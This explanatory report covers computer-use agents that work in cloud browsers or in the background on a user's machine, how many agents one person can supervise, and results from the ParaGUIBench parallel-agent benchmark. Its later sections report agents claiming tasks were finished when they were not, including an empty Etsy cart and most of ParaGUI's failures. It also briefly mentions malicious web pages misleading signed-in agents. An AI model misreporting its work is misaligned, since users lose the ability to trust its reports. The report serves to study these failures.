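
This method adds little time. Nous Research, whose Hermes Agent uses Cua's software, estimates an extra 5 to 20 milliseconds per action on a Mac, while a model may need several seconds to decide what to click. The greater risk is that the method will stop working. Nous Research warns that Apple can change its private functions in any system update.

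### Codex, Claude and Gemini on the Mac

The companies describe background work on the Mac in similar terms, but their products differ in how much of the machine they leave free for the user.

Codex needs macOS permission to record the screen and to use the accessibility interface. It also asks before using each application, unless the user has permanently approved it. OpenAI does not let Codex operate terminal applications or Codex itself, since either could be a way around its security rules. Codex also cannot enter an administrator's password or approve the Mac's security prompts.

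In May 2026, OpenAI addressed the problem that people lock their computers when they leave, which can block an agent working on the user's machine. MacRumors' *OpenAI's Codex Can Now Use Your Mac Even When It's Locked* (2026) reports that a user can send a task from a phone and have Codex operate a locked Mac with its screen off, as long as the Mac is running. Once the user switches the feature on, Codex installs a component that takes part in the Mac's unlocking process. When a task needs an application, Codex briefly unlocks the Mac and covers every display so that nobody can see the desktop. If anyone touches the keyboard or mouse, Codex locks the Mac again and does not unlock it until the user has done so by hand.

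Anthropic gave Claude control of the Mac's screen in March 2026, and in early September it let Claude work in background windows. Android Authority's *Here's how both Claude and you can use the same computer simultaneously* (2026) describes the new version as a beta for Pro and Max subscribers. Background work is the default on macOS 15 or later, but users can return to the old arrangement by choosing "Full control" in the settings. The computer has to stay awake with the Claude app open.

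Google's version is part of the Gemini app for Mac and, according to Google's undated announcement, is limited to English-language users in the United States. Google describes an "isolated background window" with a live preview in the chat, so the user can watch without changing windows. The user chooses which applications Gemini may open. Google does not explain in the announcement what isolates the window, but one of its examples is taking addresses from PDF files on the Mac and entering them in shipping forms, so the window is clearly not cut off from the user's files.

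A browser inside the agent's own app is a simpler alternative when the task needs only websites. The ChatGPT desktop app has one for Mac and Windows, described in OpenAI's *Using the built-in browser in the ChatGPT desktop app*, and Claude's desktop app has one too. The app controls this browser directly, so the agent doesn't need to click in another app's window. The user can see the same page as the agent and sign in there. ChatGPT's built-in browser keeps its cookies and history separate from those of the user's usual browser.

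### When the agent still has to come to the front

Some programs cannot be operated in the background. Games and drawing programs such as Blender accept input only from the stream that carries the real mouse, and some applications respond only when they are in front. Cua's documentation lists methods for the agent to try in order. The agent starts with the accessibility action, then tries a background click at a position. For a web page, it can also act on the page's underlying structure. If nothing else works, it brings the window to the front, clicks, and restores the application the user was in. With Blender, the user will see the pointer jump.

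Claude asks for permission the first time in each session that a task needs the full screen, so a user who has left the room may come back to find the agent blocked, waiting for an answer.

Failed background clicks are harder to notice than a window that jumps to the front. Applications built on browser technology can show a new value in the accessibility tree without having applied it. Cua's software therefore labels the result of each action as confirmed, unverifiable or probably without effect, and signals when the agent should try the next method. The problem is worse on Windows, where an ordinary program is not allowed to control a window that runs with administrator rights. According to Nous Research, a click on such a window returns success but does nothing, while the screenshot looks normal. An agent that trusted this result could move on and finish the task incorrectly without noticing.

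Background work is less mature outside the Mac. Bonacci (2026) says in *Inside Windows computer-use* that Windows was harder because its applications come from many generations of programming tools that handle input differently. On Wayland, a newer display system for Linux, Cua's software blocks some background keystrokes because they might land in the wrong application.

In June 2026, Codex worked in the foreground on Windows. *Codex Computer Use on Windows* (Vaughan, 2026), an independent blog post, explains that the agent takes over the desktop for the whole task because it relies on capturing the visible screen. Vaughan concludes that the practical approach is to start a task, leave the computer to Codex and follow the work from a phone or another machine. Cua had released background control for Windows the month before, so the restriction probably came from OpenAI's design of Codex rather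 than from Windows.

### Whose shopping cart?

The two designs differ most visibly on websites that need a login, because a cloud browser starts out signed in to none of them, while an agent in the user's own browser can use the user's existing logins.

This probably explains why, in The Verge's test of ChatGPT agent, the reviewer's Etsy cart was empty after the agent reported adding five lamps. An online shop usually ties a cart to the customer's account or, if the customer hasn't signed in, to a browser cookie. The agent's browser wasn't signed in to the reviewer's account and didn't have the reviewer's cookies, so any lamps it added were probably in a guest cart that existed only in that browser.

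Signing in through takeover mode before the search, or using an agent that worked in the reviewer's own browser, would probably have prevented this. But background agents do not always use that browser. OpenAI suggests that people who want to keep browsing while Codex works should ask it to use a different browser, and the built-in browsers in the ChatGPT and Claude apps are also separate from the user's usual one. An agent that fills a cart in any of these without a login could cause the same misunderstanding on the user's own computer.

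A cloud browser that remembers logins avoids repeated sign-ins but creates another risk. Notebookcheck points out that while the login lasts, the cookie in ChatGPT's cloud browser is enough to enter the account without the password or the second security code. OpenAI's sign-in form keeps the password from the model, but the model still controls a signed-in browser, so a malicious web page can mislead the agent into misusing the account.

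An agent in the user's own browser carries the same risk on every site where the user is signed in. OpenAI warns that sites may treat whatever Codex does there as the user's own actions. Microsoft avoids this in business systems by giving each agent its own identity, with cryptographic credentials instead of a password, so the logs show whether an employee or an agent made a change. This works where a company runs the systems and can create accounts for its agents, but an agent shopping on Etsy has to use the shopper's account.

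### Websites that block agents

Websites often block traffic that looks automated, and they can easily suspect a browser running in a data centre. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Work's Cloud browser allowlisting* explains that the browser now attaches a cryptographic signature to each request, which a website can check against a public key to confirm that the request came from ChatGPT. Site owners can then let ChatGPT through a firewall that blocks other automated visitors. They can also easily use the signature to block ChatGPT, as some shops may want to.

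An agent in the user's own browser uses the user's internet connection and cookies, so its visits look much more like the user's. Websites will probably block it less often as a result, but their owners are less likely to know that an agent is visiting.

Where the agent runs also matters for private websites. If the office's visitor form opens only on the office network, an agent on an employee's laptop can reach it but a consumer cloud browser cannot. Microsoft's Cloud PCs can belong to a company's own network of accounts and devices, so they are a better cloud option for such a form.

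Some blocks come from the vendor, and neither design removes them. OpenAI kept a list of websites that ChatGPT agent could not visit, and business customers could ask for additions. Anthropic blocks Claude from some applications by default, including trading platforms and cryptocurrency apps.

### Private files

A cloud desktop contains none of the user's data until the user adds it. The cloud browser in ChatGPT cannot access the tabs, history or saved passwords on the user's computer. If a malicious page misleads the agent, the damage is limited to that browser, the sites it is signed in to and any connected services.

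An agent that works in separate windows on the user's machine stays out of the user's way but can still reach the user's data. Anthropic states that no sandbox, or protective barrier, separates Claude from the user's applications. Claude can see whatever is visible in the applications the user has approved. Permission for one application can also have effects in another. If Claude clicks a link in an email program, the link may open in Chrome even if the user never gave Claude access to Chrome. Anthropic can stop Claude from seeing the Chrome window, but it cannot stop the link from opening.

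Under both designs, a model in a data centre processes the agent's screenshots. OpenAI stored ChatGPT agent's screenshots with the conversation and removed them from its systems within 90 days of the user deleting it. A limited number of its staff and contractors could view the material for purposes such as investigating abuse. Codex's screenshots fall under the user's ChatGPT data settings. A cloud desktop therefore protects files the agent doesn't need, but the files it works with leave the user's computer under either design.

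### Cost and the number of tasks at once

Running an agent on a cloud desktop means paying for a second computer as well as for the model. Android Authority's *You can finally try Google's AI tool that controls your Chrome browser* (2025) reported that Google at first offered Mariner's ten virtual machines only in its AI Ultra plan, which cost $250 a month. Microsoft charges for agents' use of its Cloud PCs by usage instead of a fixed monthly fee, and sharing machines between agents leaves fewer of them idle. But a company that wants its agents to start quickly pays for machines that are ready in advance, even while they wait.

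OpenAI's $20 ChatGPT plan allowed 40 agent messages a month. New requests counted toward the limit, but a user's answers to the agent's questions did not. Each run of a scheduled task also counted, so one daily report would have used about 30 of the 40.

A background agent uses a computer the user already owns, so the vendor pays only for the model. It also needs less setup, since the applications are already installed and signed in. However, the agent takes up some of the computer's capacity, and the user has to leave the computer running.

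Each cloud desktop has its own pointer and keyboard, so a company can run as many agents at once as it has machines for. Agents on one Mac share a screen, a keyboard and the system's focus, which limits how many can work at once. Cua's software lets each agent have its own session and coloured cursor, but the cursor is only a visual marker for the user. The software accepts direct mouse and keyboard input from one agent at a time.

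This queue should cause little delay. If three agents each need five seconds to decide on an action, and each action occupies the Mac's input for 20 milliseconds, together they use the input for 60 milliseconds in every five seconds, or just over one percent of the time. Conflicts over the same window are more likely to cause trouble. Two agents editing one spreadsheet can undo each other's work, and an agent operating the browser window the user is reading will get in the way. Bonacci and colleagues advise giving each agent its own set of windows. The number of agents a Mac can run at once therefore depends on how many tasks can stay in separate applications or windows, as well as on its memory and processor.

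The vendors' published limits on parallel tasks are mostly vague. Google gave a number for Mariner, but OpenAI told Operator's users that they could run several tasks at once, such as ordering a mug on Etsy while booking a campsite, by starting new conversations.

| Product | Launch | Where the agent works | Tasks at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | January 2025 | Browser on OpenAI's servers | Several, one per conversation |
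| Project Mariner, web version | May 2025 | Google's virtual machines | Up to ten |
| ChatGPT agent | July 2025 | Virtual computer on OpenAI's servers | Limited, with no figure given |
| Windows 365 for Agents | Described in January 2026 | Cloud PCs from a shared pool | As many as the customer's pool allows |
| Codex on Mac | April 2026 | Background windows | Several, with no figure given |
| ChatGPT Work | July 2026 | Cloud browser or the desktop app | No figure given |
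| Claude on Mac, background version | September 2026 | Background windows, or the full screen with permission | No figure given |
| Gemini on Mac | Undated announcement | Background window with live preview | No figure given |

The two designs are also merging. ChatGPT Work can run in the cloud or on the user's computer. Cloud conversations appear on all of the user's devices, while local ones stay on the computer where they began. For the twelve visitors, a user could run the job in the cloud if the form is on the public web and they are about to close their laptop, or on the laptop if the form needs the office network.

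## Does a slow task done in the background save the user time?

Even when an agent runs in the background, the user still has to explain the task, answer questions and check the result. Background work saves the user time only if these steps, plus fixing the agent's mistakes, take less time than doing the task by hand.

### What a delegated task costs the user

The user's attention time on a delegated task is the sum of four parts:

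*attention time = instructing + interruptions + checking + (chance of failure × cost of redoing)*

The agent's running time is not included because a user who has left doesn't spend that time waiting. The last part, the time spent redoing failed tasks, is an average. If the agent fails three times in ten, the user spends the full time needed to redo the task in those three cases and none in the other seven.

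In an invented example, a task takes 12 minutes by hand and an agent needs 30. The user spends 2 minutes writing the instructions, 2 on one interruption and 3 checking the result, a total of 7 minutes whether or not the agent succeeds. When it fails, the user does the whole task by hand. At a 30 percent failure rate, redoing the task adds 3.6 minutes on average, so the user spends 10.6 minutes and saves 1.4. At 50 percent, the user spends 13 minutes, one more than without the agent. The break-even failure rate is about 42 percent.

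| What the user does | Agent's failure rate | User's average minutes per task |
|---|---|---|
| Does the task by hand | No agent | 12 |
| Leaves the agent to work | 30% | 10.6 |
| Leaves the agent to work | 50% | 13 |
| Watches the agent throughout | 0% | 32 |
| Watches the agent throughout | 30% | 35.6 |

A user who watches throughout loses time even if the agent never fails, because giving the instructions takes 2 minutes and the run takes 30. In the table, this user's watching time includes answering the question and checking the work.

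Once the user has left the task running in the background, a faster agent does not reduce the time they spend on it. If the agent finished in 15 minutes instead of 30, the user would still spend 10.6 minutes. Cutting the failure rate from 30 to 10 percent would save the user 2.4 minutes, and cutting the check from 3 minutes to 1 would save 2, provided the shorter check still caught every failure. Whether the user saves time therefore depends on how reliable the agent is and how long the check takes.

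The size of the task matters too. With 7 minutes of overhead and a 30 percent failure rate, the agent saves time on average for tasks that take more than 10 minutes by hand. An hour-long task would take 25 minutes of the user's time, although longer tasks usually take longer to explain and check. But Platformer's reviewer could look up the price of an Uber in ten seconds, and no agent can save time on that, because typing the request takes about as long.

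The user can also send a failed task back to the agent. If the user spends one more minute on instructions and three on checking, and the second attempt also fails 30 percent of the time, the average falls to about 9.3 minutes. The result then arrives after an hour instead of half an hour. A second attempt helps if the agent failed by bad luck, but not if it can't operate the website at all.

### How often do agents fail?

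*EverydayBench* (2026), which tests agents on everyday digital work with live websites, suggests that failure can be more common than in the example. Codex, with access to the computer's screen and running GPT-5.6 Sol, an older model than GPT-6 Astra, passed 8 of 25 sampled tasks under a strict pass mark. That 68 percent failure rate would raise the user's time in the example to 15.2 minutes.

That assumes the user has to start again after every failure. The agent's average score on the grading rubric was 78.4, so many of the failed results were probably mostly right. If the user could repair a failed result in 3 minutes instead of redoing it in 12, the average would fall to 9 minutes even with the 68 percent failure rate. The user would still have to find the mistake first.

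On short tasks, even a fairly accurate agent may save little time. *Beyond Chat and Clicks* (2026) compared an agent working alone with people using one of two software aids. People using DOMSteer, which guides them by changing the live interface, took about three minutes per task and got every task right. Those using a chat assistant took about four minutes and got 91.7 percent right. The agent was faster than both groups but got 79.2 percent right. At that failure rate, redoing failed three-minute tasks adds an average of 38 seconds per task, so the agent saves time only if instructing it and checking its work take less than about 2.4 minutes per task.

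### When the clock still matters

Some tasks have to finish by a certain time. If a meeting starts in 20 minutes, an agent that needs 30 can't prepare for it in time, while its user could do the task in 12. Other tasks are subject to a website's time limits. The site may log the agent out partway through, as in Lee's second grocery test, or hold a theatre seat for only a few minutes. Concert tickets may sell out before the agent can buy them. Speed also matters on pages that change by themselves, such as the live dashboards and games on which *Don't Sleep, Keep Watch* (2026) tests agents.

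The user's next step may depend on the agent's result. If an agent takes half an hour to collect the invoices a manager needs to write a budget, the manager can do less urgent work in the meantime, but the budget is still delayed by half an hour. Running several agents at once can sometimes shorten this delay.

Waits of a few minutes cause a different problem. Seven of the 12 people Pu and colleagues interviewed turned to their phones or social media, and some stayed away longer than they had meant to. A user has a clear reason to leave when an agent takes half an hour. If a faster model cut the run to three minutes, the user might stay and watch, and so lose three minutes that they would not have lost with the slower agent.

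### How many agents can one person keep busy?

A user who has left one agent running may start another, but there is a limit to how many one person can supervise at once. Robotics researchers worked out how to estimate this limit more than 20 years ago. *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions* (Olsen and Goodrich) defines neglect time as how long a robot can go without attention before its performance drops below an acceptable level, and interaction time as how long the person then needs to get it working properly again. Fan-out, the number of robots one person can operate at once, is neglect time divided by interaction time, plus one for the robot the person is attending to while the others run.

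For a screen-operating agent, neglect time lasts until the agent has a question, gets stuck or finishes. Suppose it can work alone for 12 minutes and then needs 3 minutes of attention. The fan-out is then 12/3 + 1 = 5. Once the user has spent 3 minutes on each of five agents in turn, the first has worked alone for 12 minutes and needs attention again, so a sixth agent would have to wait.

Five agents therefore take up all of the user's time. A user who wants to do other work in the meantime has to run fewer. Two agents would take 6 of every 15 minutes and leave 9 free.

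Fan-out also doesn't measure how much time the agents save. In the 12-minute example, each task takes 30 minutes of the agent's time and 10.6 of the user's, including the redone work, so the fan-out is nearly four. A user who kept four agents busy would finish a task every 10.6 minutes, compared with every 12 by hand. At a 50 percent failure rate, the user could still keep three agents busy but would finish fewer tasks than by doing them all by hand.

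If the agent slowed to an hour per task, the fan-out would rise to between six and seven, but the user would not finish any more tasks. Olsen and Goodrich point out the same weakness in neglect time. A slower robot takes longer to reach the next obstacle, so its operator can ignore it for longer, but it also takes longer to reach its target.

### Why the real number is lower

*Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments* (Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues, 2005) describes the formula as an upper bound for identical, independent robots. The formula also assumes that the robots need attention one at a time. If one of the five agents has a problem that takes 8 minutes to fix instead of 3, the others wait up to 5 minutes longer, and the user has no spare time to catch up. If all five stop at the same moment, the last one waits 12 minutes. Agents often do nothing while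 they wait, so fewer than five are working at any one time.

Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, give an example with two Codex agents that stop at the same time. One needs to know which time zone defines a business day in a sales report, and the other needs to know whether a customer can combine a coupon with a loyalty discount. Using a mathematical model, they show that the best order for answering depends on all the waiting questions, so a user cannot simply score each agent separately and work down the list.

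*Predicting Controller Capacity in Remote Supervision of Multiple Unmanned Vehicles* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008) estimated the effect of such delays on drone operators. When waiting times were added to a simulation, the number of drones one operator could control fell by up to 67 percent. Most of the delay came from operators losing track of the situation, and some came from queues. Even in a highly automated system that needed the operator only for exceptions, the number fell by 36 percent. If the same reductions applied to the five agents, the user could manage about three if they needed help only with exceptions, and fewer than two in the worst case. These numbers are only illustrative, because delays are less serious in office software than in flying.

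Interaction time also grows with the number of agents, because the user has to choose which one to help, remember what it was doing and work out what went wrong. Olsen and Goodrich thought that regaining context was probably the biggest limit on fan-out, however capable the robots were. If regaining context added one minute to each visit, the fan-out in the example would drop from five to four.

Distrust shortens neglect time. *Fan-Out Revisited* (2025) distinguishes how long a robot can work alone from how long its operator thinks it can. As the gap between the two widens, the number of robots an operator manages falls further below the theoretical limit. In the paper's experiment, the two most common formulas both overestimated that number. A user who checks after 6 minutes on an agent that could have worked for 12 has a fan-out of three instead of five by the older formula.

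For *ParallelPilot*, Long, Shi and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 developers who had run coding agents in parallel. The developers had started doing so mostly to fill the time they spent waiting for one agent. Eight said they usually ran three sessions at once. Even so, developers missed agents that had stalled or needed an answer. One, who ran five or six at a time, was "pretty much always answering questions from the machine".

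### What an interruption costs

Each extra agent brings more interruptions, and the two minutes allowed in the example may not be enough. *Now where was I again?* (Medical Xpress, 2009) describes a Cardiff University experiment in which people doing a simple seven-step computer task took longer than normal over the next step, even after a five-second interruption. Monk found in *The Residual Disruption Effect in Interrupted Task Performance* that the effect continues after people resume the task. Iqbal and Horvitz (2007) cite research showing that people take longer to resume when interrupted at a moment of high mental effort. An agent cannot avoid those moments if it has no information about what its user is doing.

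*The Cost of Interrupted Work* (Mark, Gudith and Klocke, 2008) describes an experiment in which people completed interrupted tasks in less time than uninterrupted ones, with no difference in quality. They compensated for the interruptions by working faster, but reported more stress, frustration, time pressure and effort. Supervising agents may therefore strain users in ways that measuring time doesn't capture.

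These results do not support the often-quoted claim that people need 23 minutes to recover from an interruption. That figure comes from observations of office workers, not from the experiment. Mark (2008) reports that people resumed 81.9 percent of interrupted work on the same day, after 23 minutes and 15 seconds on average. She told Gallup that they did about two other tasks before returning. Most of the 23 minutes was probably spent on that other work.

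Counting 23 minutes instead of 2 for one interruption would raise the user's total attention time in the example from 10.6 to 31.6 minutes, and would make most background agents look useless. A much smaller error can also change the answer. If the interruption took 5 minutes, the total would be 13.6, and the user would have spent less time without the agent.

### Has anyone measured the saving?

No published study seems to have measured how many minutes background computer-use agents save people in their ordinary work. The closest evidence is a laboratory experiment in *Sidekick* (Chang, Xu and colleagues, 2026). Thirty people solved arithmetic problems in eight-minute sessions while an agent, running Claude Sonnet 4.5 in a virtual machine, copied students' scores into a spreadsheet. The researchers had the agent make two mistakes in every column of 16 entries to give people a reason to check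 its work.

People earned one point for a correct arithmetic answer and three for a correct spreadsheet entry, because an entry took a person about three times as long. They lost 12 points for a wrong entry. When people did both jobs themselves, they averaged 115 points. With an agent that reported its progress in an ordinary chat window, they averaged 148, or 29 percent more. With Sidekick, a display that shows the agent's state in colour and replays its actions when the user returns, they averaged 162, but the difference from the chat window was not statistically significant. A third version, which put short text summaries in a small separate window, averaged 139, which was not a statistically reliable improvement on working alone. Some people took this version's unchanging colour as a sign that all was well.

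Users still spent time watching the agent. With the chat window, they switched to the agent about 13 times per session and stayed for about 13 seconds each time, or nearly three of the eight minutes in total. With Sidekick, monitoring took just under two minutes, but the differences in switching and monitoring time were not statistically significant. One participant said that "monitoring becomes an extra task". Even so, people rated the workload lower with an agent than without one.

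The experiment therefore shows that people can get more done with a background agent, even one that makes mistakes. It cannot show how many minutes they would save at work, because the score depends on the 12-point penalty. The researchers chose that figure after pilot tests in which people overlooked errors when the penalty was smaller and avoided the agent when it was larger. Eight minutes is also too short for anyone to leave and come back later, the situation in which a background agent should help most.

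### Coding agents as an analogy

Companies have used coding agents for longer than computer-use agents and keep detailed records of the results. Coding agents mostly edit files instead of clicking through applications, so these records are only an analogy, but they show what can happen when agents produce work faster than people can check it.

He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, studied a software company whose technology chief had set a goal of doubling engineers' output with AI. They measured output in pull requests, proposed code changes that colleagues normally review before they go into the product. Between early 2025 and April 2026, the average rose from 21.2 to 44.3 pull requests per active developer per month, a 2.09-fold increase. Their more cautious estimate, which compares developers with colleagues in the same month, is a 1.46-fold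 increase.

Reviewing did not keep up with the number of pull requests, which grew 3.1 times while the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5 times, so each reviewer's load doubled. The share that received any human review fell from 89 to 68 percent, and the share with a written human comment fell from 39 to 21 percent. Automated reviewers took over much of the work. Pull requests labelled as AI-authored also took about 20 percent longer to get from the first human review to a merge (acceptance into the product), even after the researchers adjusted for size and author.

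The developers did not gain free time either. They were active on 15.2 days a month, up from 14.1, and the share of their activity outside normal hours rose from 7 to 11 percent. The company had asked for more output, and output rose. An agent can save time on every task and still leave its user just as busy if the employer responds to faster work by assigning more.

These findings come from one company with unlimited AI budgets and many new projects, and the researchers regard its gains as close to an upper limit. Developers chose when to start using the tools, so the size of AI's effect is uncertain. The share of changes that developers later undid did not rise, which is evidence against a sudden drop in quality. But that measure misses slower damage, such as code becoming harder to maintain.

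Other studies of code review disagree about how much extra work AI-generated code creates for reviewers. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which AI-generated code needed 11.8 percent more rounds of review than human code. A study by He and colleagues found no difference in the number of rounds. In *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026), human developers' pull requests took longer to merge on average than those of any of the five agents studied, though four of the agents' requests drew more comments than the humans' did. Agents' requests may merge faster partly because people give agents simpler jobs, which is the study's suggested explanation for Codex's especially quick merges.

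Better supervision tools can help. In a second part of their study, Long and colleagues gave 16 developers short coding tasks, with and without a dashboard showing which agents needed attention. With the dashboard, developers completed tickets 63 percent faster and handled about one more agent at peak. But they felt no more in control and no more successful at redirecting the agents. They used agents in both conditions, so the 63 percent measures the benefit of the dashboard, not of the agents.

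Checking a screen agent's work could be harder or easier than checking a coding agent's. A reviewer can see every changed line in a pull request and reject it before it takes effect, whereas a screen agent may already have submitted the form by the time the user checks. But comparing twelve visitor entries with a list takes much less skill than reviewing code.

In both kinds of work, skipping a check may cause problems for someone other than the agent's user. An employee who doesn't check the twelve registrations saves three minutes, but if one has the wrong month, a receptionist has to deal with a visitor nobody is expecting.

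## How much faster is the work when several agents run at once?

Running separate tasks in parallel can cut the total time to that of the longest task. Suppose a user wants agents to register the twelve visitors (13 minutes), collect a folder of invoices (30 minutes) and compile a list of hotel prices (20 minutes). One agent doing these in turn needs 63 minutes. Three agents need 30, as long as the product allows three tasks at once and no agent has to wait for an answer. The batch finishes 2.1 times as fast, not three times, because two of the agents finish early. Each job still takes as long as before, and the user still has three results to check.

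Splitting a task among several agents can shorten it, but only where its parts don't depend on each other. Three agents can share the twelve registrations because no visitor's entry depends on another's. They can't split a single registration this way, because an agent can't pick a day before the calendar is open. The critical path, the longest chain of steps that must happen one after another, sets the shortest possible duration. Even with twelve agents registering one visitor each, the job would take 65 seconds.

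### How much of a task can agents share?

Amdahl's law, a standard result in computing, gives the most that splitting can achieve when coordination costs nothing. If *p* is the share of the work that can run in parallel and *n* is the number of agents, then

*speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/n)*

If 90 percent of the work can run in parallel, five agents can finish it at most 3.6 times as fast as one. If only half can, five agents can finish it at most 1.7 times as fast, and adding more can never make it more than twice as fast.

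Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems*, tested how closely teams of AI agents follow this law. They gave teams of one to five agents sets of 20 programming subtasks and varied how many subtasks depended on others. When the researchers assigned the subtasks in advance, teams sped up most when the subtasks were largely independent and hardly at all when most of them formed a chain. Even with largely independent subtasks, the typical speed-up was 2.19 times, below the law's limit.

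Teams did much worse when the agents chose their own subtasks. The median speed-up was 1.36 for teams with assigned work but 0.88 for teams that chose their own, so the typical team in the second group was slower than a single agent. Agents spent rounds sending messages without finishing anything. Sometimes two edited the same file at once and erased each other's work without noticing. The median number of failed tests rose from 4 to 19. These were coding agents, but screen-operating agents can have the same problems when they share a document.

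### How ParaGUIBench counts steps

In July 2026, Yu, Li and colleagues introduced ParaGUIBench in *Beyond Sequential Interaction*. They believe it is the first benchmark for several screen-operating agents working in parallel on separate desktops. They also built ParaGUI, a system in which a planner model divides a task among up to five agents, called workers.

ParaGUI works in rounds. In each round, the planner sends sub-tasks to one or more workers and waits until all of them have returned, so a round lasts as long as its busiest worker. The benchmark measures length in steps, and each step is one pass through the screenshot loop. If s(r, k) is the number of steps that worker k takes in round r, then

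*critical-path steps = Σᵣ maxₖ s(r, k)*

*total steps = Σᵣ Σₖ s(r, k)*

*step reduction = steps a single agent takes on the same task ÷ critical-path steps*

*parallelism degree = total steps ÷ critical-path steps*

The first formula adds up the largest step count from each round, and the second adds up every worker's steps.

In one of the benchmark's tasks, the agents have to colour every month with a negative profit red in a folder of workbooks. One worker first opens the folder and reports that it holds five workbooks, and the planner then gives five workers one workbook each. If the first worker takes 6 steps and the five workers then take 12, 10, 9, 14 and 11, the critical path is 6 + 14 = 20 steps, the total is 62, and the parallelism degree is 62/20 = 3.1. The degree is below five because four desktops are idle while one worker looks in the folder, and because four workers then finish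 before the slowest one.

A parallelism degree of 3.1 doesn't mean the team was 3.1 times as fast as a single agent would have been. If a single agent needed 50 steps for the same workbooks, the step reduction would be 2.5. If it found a shortcut and needed only 18, the step reduction would be 0.9 and the team would have been slower, although its parallelism degree would still be 3.1.

### What ParaGUIBench found

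The benchmark has 233 tasks. The largest groups are 91 online shopping tasks, 65 web searches and 42 jobs on office files. Each worker has its own full Linux desktop, and all of them can open one shared folder. Yu and colleagues score each task by checking the answer, the files, the bookmarks or the shopping cart, regardless of what the agents claim to have done.

The planner is OpenAI's GPT-5.4, and the workers run ByteDance's Seed-1.8. A worker cannot see the planner's reasoning or what the other workers did, so the planner writes self-contained sub-tasks that include every earlier result the worker needs. Without self-contained sub-tasks, success fell from 39.2 to 27.5 percent on a subset of 51 tasks. Each worker sends back only a short written report and the locations of any files, not screenshots. A worker can take at most 25 steps per sub-task, and the whole team can take at most 200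 per task.

| System | Success rate | Critical-path steps | Tokens per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| ParaGUI, up to five Seed-1.8 workers | 46.4% | 38.7 | 0.81 million |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 alone | 33.5% | 75.9 | 2.03 million |
| Seed-1.8 alone | 27.9% | 36.7 | 0.38 million |

ParaGUI succeeded more often than Claude Sonnet 4.6, the best of the four single agents in the study, with about half the steps and less than half the tokens (the units of text and image data that a model processes, which vendors usually charge by). But the two systems use different models, so the differences in their results may come partly from the models and not only from splitting the work.

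Seed-1.8 working alone is the fairer comparison. ParaGUI saved no steps on average against it and used about twice the tokens, but its success rate was 18.5 percentage points higher. The step counts make the lone agent look more efficient than it was, since it often stopped early and confidently gave a wrong answer. Yu and colleagues therefore also compared the two systems on tasks where both succeeded. On 29 shopping tasks, ParaGUI needed 31.7 steps to the lone agent's 43.1 and only 12 percent more tokens, because each worker could search a different shop. On 13 web searches, it needed more steps, 31.1 to 25.6, and over four times the tokens. The lone agent's route was already short, and ParaGUI's planner had to write out full instructions for every worker in every round.

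### One, three or five workers

Yu and colleagues also ran ParaGUI with different numbers of workers on the 51-task subset, which makes it possible to separate the planner's contribution from that of parallel execution.

| System, on 51 tasks | Success rate | Critical-path steps | Tokens per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seed-1.8 alone | 17.6% | 28.3 | 0.29 million |
| Planner and one Seed-1.8 worker | 41.2% | 60.5 | 0.63 million |
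| Planner and three Seed-1.8 workers | 39.2% | 39.0 | 0.71 million |
| Planner and five Seed-1.8 workers | 39.2% | 33.3 | 0.73 million |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 alone | 35.3% | 67.1 | 1.64 million |
| Planner and five Claude Sonnet 4.6 workers | 47.1% | 50.0 | 1.98 million |

The higher success rate seems to come from the planner. With a single worker, the system solved 21 of the 51 tasks, compared with 9 for Seed-1.8 alone. With three or five workers, it solved 20. Some tasks failed because the planner divided work that one worker could have completed. Others succeeded only with several workers, because one worker would have run out of steps.

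The critical path had 45 percent fewer steps with five workers than with one, which makes the system 1.8 times as fast if every step takes the same time. Most of that gain came from the first two extra workers, and going from three to five cut only another 15 percent.

In this experiment, most of the extra tokens relative to Seed-1.8 went on planning and longer attempts, and parallel execution itself added fairly few. Adding the planner to one worker more than doubled the tokens, partly because the system kept trying where the lone agent would have given up. Going from one worker to five added only 16 percent.

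The two Claude rows give another like-for-like comparison, and Claude stops early less often. With the planner and five workers, it took 25 percent fewer steps than on its own, used 21 percent more tokens and solved six more tasks. In both comparisons, the number of steps fell by much less than a factor of five.

### Which tasks divide well

Over all 233 tasks, the parallelism degree averaged 2.13, although up to five workers were available. It was higher for web search (2.78) and shopping (2.18) because the planner could send workers to different sites. On the benchmark's 19 serial tasks, in which every step depends on the one before, the degree was about 1.1, so the planner mostly avoided starting needless workers. The success rate was much the same for serial and divisible tasks.

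On 12 document-search tasks, ParaGUI gave each worker a separate file and succeeded 75 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent for Claude alone. The parallelism degree was only 1.21, so the benefit was mostly higher accuracy. Yu and colleagues attribute it to keeping the files apart, because a single agent that reads them all can mix up their contents.

When several workers had to fill in the same document, the benefit disappeared. On the benchmark's ten tasks that require agents to look up information and write it into one shared file, ParaGUI and Claude each solved one, but ParaGUI took more steps (59.2 against 48.0). The planner had to tell each worker which part of the file to edit, and it couldn't reliably keep those parts separate. Entering the twelve visitors could be split safely on a web form that saves each entry separately, but not in one shared spreadsheet.

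Dividing a task also loses information, because workers get a written account of earlier steps instead of the screens. Yu and colleagues tested the planner with one worker on the standard OSWorld tasks. This setup scored 59.1 percent overall, against 51.5 for Seed-1.8 alone, with its largest gains in spreadsheets and presentations, where a sub-task can be as simple as entering a formula in a given cell. But it scored lower than Seed-1.8 in Chrome (45.7 percent against 63.0) and in the image editor GIMP (65.4 against 80.8), where the next step often depends on how the screen looked a moment ago. They suggest letting each worker keep its own screenshots from one round to the next, but they haven't tested this.

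### Failures that look like successes

ParaGUI failed 125 of the 233 tasks, and Yu and colleagues checked the traces of all 125 by hand. In 111 of them (89 percent), the failure was a silent miscompletion, meaning that ParaGUI reported the task as finished when it was not. In the other 14, it gave up openly or ran out of steps. Since ParaGUI solved 108 tasks, only about half of its reports that a task was finished were correct.

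The most common cause, in 59 of the 111 cases, was one worker making a mistake on a sub-task it should have been able to do, such as misreading a value or clicking the wrong place. In 19 more, a worker claimed success on a task it had not solved. Running in parallel did not create these problems, since a single agent can make both kinds of mistake, and Seed-1.8 alone also tended to finish confidently with wrong answers.

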